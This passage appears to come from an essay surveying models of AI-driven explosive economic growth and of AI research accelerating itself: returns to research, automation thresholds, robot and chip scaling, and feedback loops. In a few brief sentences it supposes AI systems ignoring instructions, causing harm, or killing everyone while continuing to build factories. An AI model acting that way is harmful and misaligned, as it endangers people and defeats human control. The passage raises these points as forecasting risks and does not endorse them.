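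A steady growth rate today is evidence against Roodman's curve but not against Hanson's modes, within which growth is supposed to be steady. Roodman's checks also support separate modes. For a series of past dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its simulated paths with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulated paths. If growth followed a single curve with random shocks, the model's predictions should not miss in the same direction several times in a row.

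Hanson's account has its own weakness, since it rests on only two transitions. These are little evidence of whether or when a third will come, and a curve in several pieces will nearly always fit the data better than a single curve. Hanson's modes therefore make explosive growth conceivable, but they don't establish when it would happen.

### How much the early data can support

Early figures for world output are estimates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies a population of 4 million by $400 per person, an approximation of bare subsistence. The early output series mostly restates population figures, so it provides little independent confirmation of the population curves. Those figures are also rough. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but historians infer the numbers for most other places and periods from scattered evidence.

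These errors matter more for some claims than for others. If the true population in 10,000 BCE was half or double Yakovenko's 4.5 million, average growth up to 1693 would be 0.05% or 0.04% a year, still a tiny fraction of the modern rate. So we can safely say that growth is far faster now than it was before industry. Whether growth rose smoothly between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE is much less certain, because the increases are small and errors could easily hide or create them.

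The choice of curve is correspondingly uncertain. *Hominid evolution* (2010) argues that a single hyperbola, which reaches infinity around 2040, fits world population fairly well from the Palaeolithic to modern times. But that curve implies a population of about 20 million in 10,000 BCE, more than four times the estimate Yakovenko uses.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population data and found that no single hyperbola covers them. His account has four stages:

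- From 10,000 to 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
- From 3000 BCE to 1700 CE it was super-exponential but slow. That curve reaches infinity only in 3130, and would have given a population of about 0.8 billion today.
- From about 1700 to 2000 it was hyperbolic, heading for infinity in 2030. The yearly increase in population quadrupled at the start of this stage.
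- Since 2000 the data have left the hyperbola, and Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

The refit supports the objection that one event, the industrial take-off, accounts for most of the acceleration in these curves. Population growth was already speeding up before 1700, but the earlier trend puts infinite population 1,100 years away rather than a few decades. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide and population rose together from 1700 to 2000. If cheap energy drove the take-off, an unlimited supply of researchers might not be enough to repeat it. The effects of energy and ideas are hard to separate, however, because people needed ideas such as the steam engine to use coal.

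Yakovenko's own forecast that world population will peak in 2030 looks doubtful. The current population of about 8.3 billion is already above his predicted peak, although part of the difference may come from the World Bank series he used, which runs slightly below the United Nations figures. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko argues that growth cannot keep speeding up once its timescale approaches a human lifetime, but he bases this on an analogy with physics rather than on evidence about families.

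Defenders of the long-run view can concede most of this. Their argument requires that growth accelerated greatly at least once because of a feedback that could return, but it doesn't depend on a smooth curve or a reliable date.

The steady growth in the richest countries since the late nineteenth century is a harder problem, because research became a profession in that period and the number of researchers rose enormously. If more researchers meant faster growth, growth should apparently have sped up. Davidson answers in his post that in the most plausible models ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. Those models do not predict acceleration after 1880. They predict acceleration only if extra output leads to more people, or to machines that can stand in for them.

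This reply removes the conflict with the evidence, but it weakens the historical argument. If growth speeds up only when output can buy more researchers, the long record cannot show that explosive growth is due. The forecast then depends on whether AI can do enough of the work of research and production.

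## The case that machines replacing workers would make growth explosive

If AI could do every job, a country could buy more labour just as it now buys more machines. Most growth models then predict much faster growth, including models economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. The argument doesn't depend on population figures from 10,000 BCE, but it does assume that machine workers are cheap compared with what they produce and that no other input runs short.

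### Growth when money can buy every input

Capital alone runs into diminishing returns because the supply of workers stays fixed. If a bakery could buy robot bakers as well as ovens, it could double both, and so double its loaves. Across a fully automated economy, output per dollar of capital would stop falling as capital accumulates. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the growth rate of such an economy as:

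g = sq − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, q is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. If people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital yields a third of a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. For it to grow by 30%, each dollar of capital would have to yield $1.40 of output a year, so a machine would have to produce output worth its own price in under nine months.

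| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 25% investment | Growth with 50% investment |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 (United States, 2019) | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 20% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 45% |
| $1.40 | 30% | 65% |

Erdil and Besiroglu use figures of about $20 trillion for US output and $70 trillion for US capital. At that ratio of output to capital (q), a fully automated economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow by only about 2% a year. Unlike today's economy, it could keep growing without more people or better technology, but its growth would be explosive only if q rose about fivefold or people invested far more.

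### What a machine worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate growth from the price of a machine worker as productive as the average American. They roughly estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain, they calculate, a machine worker would cost about $15,000 at recent chip prices. In their model, each machine worker gets about $6,400 of other equipment and produces about $32,000 a year, so each dollar of capital yields about $1.50 of output a year (q ≈ 1.5). An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year, even with no technological progress.

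The growth rate depends heavily on the price of a machine worker. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, a machine worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. Many jobs also require a body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and adding that to the $15,000 lowers growth to 7%. But prices may fall. The cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, and at that rate $150,000 would become $15,000 in a little over eight years. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, draws on this work to say that general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 would bring 30% growth.

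The 30% figure also leaves out depreciation, even though the same calculation uses a chip lifetime of only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if capital lost about 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output to grow as fast.

Their assumption about equipment is even more generous. An American worker has about $390,000 of capital and produces about $110,000 a year. In the model, a machine worker has less than 2% as much equipment but produces 29% as much output. This follows from setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates elsewhere in the paper that run from 0.45 to 0.87. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same $15,000 machine worker would bring growth of about 11%. Even free machine workers would bring only 19%, because the economy would be short of buildings and equipment. Reaching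 30% would require more investment or better technology.

### Automating production and automating research

Better technology raises q, so growth speeds up even if technology improves at a steady rate. If q started at one third and rose by 2% a year, growth would take about 72 years to climb from 3.3% to 30%. If q rose by 10% a year, it would take 15 years. How soon full automation leads to explosive growth therefore depends heavily on whether machines also speed up research.

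Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when research and production together would make growth accelerate without limit. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that 1% more research effort eventually improves US technology by about 0.32%. If 1% more of every input that money can buy raises output by d%, then expanding both research and those inputs by 1% raises output by (d + 0.32)%. When this total exceeds 1%, output grows faster than the inputs, the next round of investment is proportionally larger, and growth is hyperbolic. This happens if d is above 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines, robots and buildings has to raise output by only about 60%, whereas economists usually expect it to double output.

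This is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show how soon growth would reach 30%. It also assumes that ideas and researchers matter most for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some economists consider institutions, such as laws and property rights, more fundamental.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023; revised version published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) conclude that automating only production affects growth very differently from automating only research. If machines can make more machines without human help, growth rises greatly under almost any standard assumptions. If AI does the research but people must still do the production, the long-run gain may be small. For example, with the Bloom estimate and a population growing 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

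The gain is small because the supply of workers still limits output, and so limits how many AI researchers the economy can support. Research could still surge for a time, because spending on information-processing equipment is under 2% of US GDP and could grow a great deal before it took many resources from the rest of the economy. The surge might also speed the arrival of machines that automate production. Software research may have a stronger feedback loop than research as a whole, in which case automating it could accelerate growth by itself.

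Trammell and Korinek add that full automation could happen without a breakthrough in cost. If machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. A machine that costs ten times as much as a person for the same work would become competitive after 116 years if its price never fell and wages rose by 2% a year.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

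In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can handle increasingly complex tasks over time, in line with trends in computing. The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

- In the business-as-usual scenario, there are always harder tasks left for people, and output grows by about 2% a year.
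- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse sooner.
- In the last scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates.

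Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast capital grows. More machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but fast automation leaves too many people competing for too few tasks.

Once automation is complete, growth settles at about 18% a year, which doubles output in just over four years but falls short of the 30% standard for explosive growth. Latham-Proença traces the 18% to three numbers. Each dollar of capital produces $0.50 of output a year, 10% of capital wears out each year, and people invest 56% of output because returns are so high. If they still invested 25%, growth would be 2.5%. Latham-Proença borrows the 18% as a benchmark for his own calculator and says he has no credible estimate of output per dollar of capital for an economy of robots, data centres, mines and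 power plants. Nobody has observed such an economy, so this is probably the least well-supported number in all of these models.

### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the development of AI to a growth model. Investment buys more and better chips and better algorithms, so AI can do more tasks and the economy can run more AI workers. The extra output funds further investment. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back total output.

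Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%. The task percentages include every task AI can do, whether or not firms use it for them. The default run also projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely at the time of publication.

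They therefore added three frictions. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks to AI cannot move to others. With all three frictions, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asia's economies grew in their best years of the twentieth century. Growth passes 30% only around full automation.

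Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth stayed so high. But the frictions make a large difference. Without them, growth is explosive even when AI can do only half of tasks. GATE leaves out the difficulty of building robots, the slow spread of new technology and the market power of large firms, but it also leaves out general improvements in technology, which would add to growth.

The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, which is far more than it did. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest AI projects, had commitments of $500 billion. Accounting for two of the frictions lowers the ideal share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see problems that the model leaves out.

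### How likely Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu think it is

Davidson examined a wide range of growth models and found that most predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. For this to happen, AI would have to greatly speed up automation across production, research and the introduction of new technology. Davidson also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than people assume, because in many theories growth stays constant only if one parameter has an exact value, just as r must equal 1 in the growth equation. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth is what kept economic growth steady, so without advanced AI he expects both to slow together.

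Every economist in the fullest survey Davidson could find disagreed with him, thinking it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But they were given no information about AI, and few specialised in forecasts over such long periods.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66% if AI can do nearly all work, and call anything below 20% unreasonably low. They also rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent such growth.

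| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% |
| AI systems do not reliably do what people intend | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer human work | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
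| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

If these objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeds would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher range because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of capable AI systems can get round one bottleneck, they can probably get round others. That is reasonable, but their final estimate therefore depends as much on a judgement about how the objections are related as on the analysis of each.

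### Energy, land and materials

Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that the share is not clearly rising. If it stayed at 5% in an automated economy, long-run growth would be twenty times the rate at which technology improves, compared with about one and a half times today. Technology improving by 1.5% a year could then sustain 30% annual growth. But the economy would approach that rate slowly. Starting from about 3% growth and investing a quarter of its output, it would take more than sixty years to reach even 13%, unless its machines were much more productive than today's capital.

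The share might not stay at 5%. A low share means resources are not very scarce now, but it could rise quickly if demand grew faster than people learned to economise. Physical quantities better show how much room is left for growth. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu put built-up land at about 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres. If output needed as much energy and land per dollar as it does now, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in about 16 years and the sunlight in about 32. Materials seem less likely to set a lasting limit, because even the "rare-earth" metals in electronics are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, and people can use energy to extract them.

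Resources therefore mainly limit how long explosive growth could last, rather than preventing it. They could still slow its start, because solar panels, power lines and storage must be built before sunlight can be used.

A bottleneck that nobody has thought of is harder to assess. Growth sped up about thirtyfold from the time of the first farming societies before it hit a bottleneck, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this one case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure after examining land, energy and capital individually.

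### How fast factories, chips and robots can multiply

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Hadshar expect AI first to direct human workers, then to run factories in which robots build more robots, and finally to use machines that assemble products at a microscopic scale. They estimate that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. This estimate combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more people in manual jobs. If the tenfold rise took five years, output would grow by 58% a year before robots replaced anyone. The tripling is the largest factor, and it depends on how much better AI could manage a firm, which no one has yet measured across an economy.

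Davidson and Hadshar think that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The growth rate would still depend on what share of output people consumed. If doubling in a year required factories to reinvest all their output, an economy that invested a quarter of its output would grow by about 21% a year, again assuming 5% depreciation.

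Today's robot industry is a long way from this. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, and production would take about 15 years to reach it at that doubling rate. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which build about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if converted. The lower figure is about 6,000 times current humanoid production.

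Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, in three and a half years they could run as many virtual researchers as there are workers in the US, about 180 million. But chip production can outgrow the rest of the economy only while it is a small part of it, and chips alone cannot do physical work such as bricklaying.

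The time it takes to build things would also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say the effect would be slight, but their own equation suggests it would be larger. An economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by 24% if investment takes a year on average to become working capital, and by 21% if it takes two. Among large economies, China has come closest to such speeds, averaging 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, largely by adopting technology that other countries had already developed. Davidson replies that some companies manage to grow by 30% a year and that bacteria can double in minutes. These examples show that fast growth is physically possible, but the world economy, unlike a company, cannot hire workers and buy parts from an economy much larger than itself.

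### Regulation and the preference for human work

Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, ban AI from certain jobs or limit the data developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because a country that broke them could gain so much. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England, which barred skilled workers from emigrating and banned the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

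The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries. It is weaker evidence about whether a government can restrict a technology's use at home, for which nuclear power is a better comparison. Governments can also act quickly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in 2026.

Davidson thinks one permissive country would be enough for explosive growth, though its growth would take time to affect the world total. If a country with 10% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would take more than nine years to reach half of world output, and world growth would then be about 16%.

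Customers may also limit automation by preferring human workers. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as work that people might still want other people to do. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if such work made up a quarter of the economy and other goods were poor substitutes for it, output could rise eightfold if machines made everything else abundant. If that rise took eight years, output would grow by nearly 30% a year, but if it took twenty, the rate would be only 11%. They think it more realistic that only 5% to 10% of tasks would stay with people and that other goods would be much better substitutes. On those assumptions, output could rise more than a thousandfold.

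These gains depend on assuming practically unlimited machine output in every automated task. In Latham-Proença's more conservative calculator, growth rises to 7.7% a year, instead of 18%, if machines take over only half of the work people now do.

### Deliberate limits on AI and growth

Some people want to prevent explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that it could be catastrophic for the environment, because efficiency gains tend to make products cheaper, which leads people to consume more. In the paper, O'Neill and colleagues favour caps on resource use and AI that serves as a tool rather than acting on its own. They also want economic policy to aim at human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher GDP.

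This argument is about what societies should do, so it affects a growth forecast only if they do it. A cap on energy or materials could limit growth even if AI became very capable. A fixed cap on the computing power used to train AI would probably become less effective over time. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing needed for a given AI ability halves about every year. At that rate, after ten years a developer within the cap could build an AI that would have taken a thousand times as much computing at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and more and more developers would be able to evade it.

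Companies might also limit automation without an international agreement. If AI systems often ignored instructions or caused harm, firms would keep people in charge of important decisions to protect themselves.

### Catastrophe before growth

AI could also cause a disaster before it transforms the economy. In a 2023 survey cited by O'Neill and colleagues, 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart, reproduced by 80,000 Hours, shows possible paths for US output per person. One rises steeply from about 2030, and another falls almost to zero around 2045.

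Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine objections, but none is that AI could end the human economy before growth took off. If advanced AI had a 10% chance of doing so, a 50% chance of explosive growth would fall to 45%. Recovery from a lesser disaster would not count as explosive growth, because their definition requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30%. The definition also relies on figures from statistical agencies. If machines killed everyone and kept building factories, output might grow explosively, but no agency would be left to measure it.

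## The case that AI research would accelerate itself

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI could take it over long before it can build houses or nurse patients. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that progress in AI research is fairly easy to measure and that AI companies would gain a great deal by automating it. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They describe a loop in which better AI systems do more research and do it faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers, and this larger workforce then builds even better AI systems.

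I. J. Good assumed that such a loop would keep accelerating, but it could also settle at a steady pace or fade. Most recent work focuses on what would happen if only software improved. A company can deploy better software almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install. If better software kept speeding up AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

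### Why the loop need not accelerate

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced the research equation that the first section applied to software:

dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β)

As before, A is software efficiency, E is research labour, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous, because research drives it but it stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

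If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, C, then E = C × A and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Extra chips would make progress faster but would not change the exponent.

Small differences in β matter a great deal. Suppose that λ is 1 and that software efficiency first doubles in six months.

- If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity in just under four years.
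- If β is 1, efficiency doubles every six months for ever.
- If β is 1.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes two years.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The loop accelerates if this ratio is above 1. Many papers call the ratio r, but it is different from the exponent r in the growth equation.

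Automation could also speed up research a great deal without causing an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would at first be about 32 times as fast as before automation. With β at 0.7, progress would then slow, but it would still be about eight times as fast as before automation after efficiency had risen a thousandfold.

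### How fast ideas get harder to find

Researchers estimate the returns, λ/β, by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. This works if efficiency has grown at a steady rate, because in the research equation steady growth requires that ratio to equal λ/β.

The eighteenfold rise in chip research effort that Bloom and colleagues found is just over four doublings. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. The returns were therefore about 5, which makes β about 0.2 if λ was 1. For the US economy as a whole, their figure of 0.32 corresponds to a β of 3.1. Ideas have been getting harder to find in both cases, but the returns to research have been much higher for chips.

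For software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate returns of 0.83 for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Davidson and Houlden settle on 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the newest estimate, 1.07, based mainly on how fast the cost of running language models has fallen.

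| Estimate | Field | Returns to research | Range | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

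Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed research.

The growth rates behind these estimates are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives returns of exactly 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth it collects range from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to 10 times a year, for all software improvements together. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns would range from 0.37 to 2.1.

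Research effort is also hard to measure. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers have grown about 2.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that companies use for experiments, which has grown faster. If research effort has tripled each year, Tadepalli's figure falls from 1.07 to 0.84, below the threshold.

A β of about 1 is therefore a reasonable central guess for software, but we can't tell from the data whether the true value is higher or lower. The data also come from research done by people. AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because many would be copies of the same system, or less, because they could share results instantly.

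### More copies or better researchers

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong for students, it is probably also wrong for copies of a mediocre AI system.

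Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold back the rest of the research, while improving capability alone spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks.

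Tadepalli measures capability with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

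On these figures, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. But the range for capability, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values too low for an explosion. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

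The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

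Software need not do all the work. AI could also design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these effects in one condition. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense of heading for a singularity, if:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

- fY is the share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI does.
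- fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research and all other research.
- βS, βH and βA measure how fast ideas get harder to find in each kind of research.
- α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, usually about one third.

Suppose that the world's effective computing power, meaning chips and software together, rises by 1%. Each term in the condition gives the percentage increase in computing power that this eventually brings about by one route. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, 1% more computing power adds 0.2% to research effort. With βH at 0.2, that makes chips 1% better, so the first increase leads to a second of the same size. The term for general research includes the factor 1/(1−α) because better technology raises output, and people invest some of that output in machinery that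 raises output again.

The paper uses a βS of 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1. With α at one third, the condition becomes:

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.48fA > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.48, or about 13%. The threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only in hardware research. All three match the paper's results.

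Hardware accounts for most of this. Without it, AI would have to do about 40% of the tasks everywhere else. Software research alone could not pass the threshold even if fully automated, because fS cannot exceed 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Automating the same share of all software research would add only 0.26 to the total.

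The low thresholds therefore depend on chip research staying as productive as it was over the past half century. If its returns fell from 5 to 2, the threshold for hardware alone would rise from 20% to 50%. An explosion confined to hardware research would be an explosion in computing power, but would raise GDP only if AI also did some of the work of production or general research.

A loop only slightly above the threshold accelerates slowly, so passing the threshold does not show how soon growth would become fast. In the paper's simulation, a singularity arrives within six years. The equations assume that each β stays constant however far technology advances. They also assume that every gain feeds back without delay, which is least realistic for hardware, since new chips often need new factories. Finally, they let AI compensate, as easily as if σ were 1, for the tasks it cannot do, though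 an extension of the model relaxes this assumption.

### Forethought's probabilities for each loop

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has put rough probabilities on these loops. Its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) examines whether progress would speed up once AI had taken over all the relevant work, if people did nothing to slow it.

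| Feedback loop | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

The probability for software reflects returns close to 1. Forethought starts from estimates for efficiency, raises them because better software also lets AI do new things, and lowers them because computing power limits experiments. It considers returns from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

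For chip technology, Forethought starts from returns of about 5 and attributes 60% of them to researchers' thinking, which leaves 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable AI, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and somewhat further because current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. That alone gives returns of 1, so any improvement in the robots would raise returns above 1. Returns are probably lower for chip production than for chip technology, but chip production gets a higher probability because the argument for it depends less on a past trend continuing.

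Forethought adds the returns of the loops together, much as the condition above adds its terms. The combined probabilities are still well below 100% because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research.

The authors made these judgements in what they call a rough research note. Each is conditional on full automation, so the overall chances are lower.

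### A reproduction number for research gains

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to gains in AI:

R = χa/h

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is how fast further progress gets harder (Burtsev writes σ for h). Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. When AI does all the research and none of the effect is lost, R equals λ/β, so this condition extends the earlier one to partial automation.

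R does not depend on how fast AI is currently improving. A company that spends heavily can make rapid progress with R below 1, and progress may look ordinary for years after R passes 1. R can also fall back below 1. As the best ideas within one approach run out, h rises, and the acceleration ends unless researchers find a new one.

Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios that begin in 2026. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With weak feedback that never takes R above 1, superintelligence still comes about 22 years sooner. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Burtsev based the 24 years on expert surveys but chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

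In this model, laboratories could also accelerate together when none could alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and, through published papers or shared tools, 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory has an R of 0.7 on its own, but together they have an R of 1.1. Measuring the loop inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

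Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. In their rough calculation, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Recent models have added at most about 9% per point, or about 60% of that threshold, though the team thinks the effect is growing.

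### Ord's theorem on generation time

The equations in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time assume that each improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that such growth is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

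The equation dA/dt = A² gives hyperbolic growth. If A starts at 1 and time is measured in units of six months, A reaches infinity after exactly six months. Now suppose instead that a new AI system arrives every six months, and that each adds the square of its predecessor's ability to the total:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

The first step doubles A, the next triples it, and the last multiplies it by 1,807. Growth is super-exponential, and after two and a half years A is more than three million times its starting value. But A will remain finite at every later date, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. A steeper rule would make A larger, but it would still be finite.

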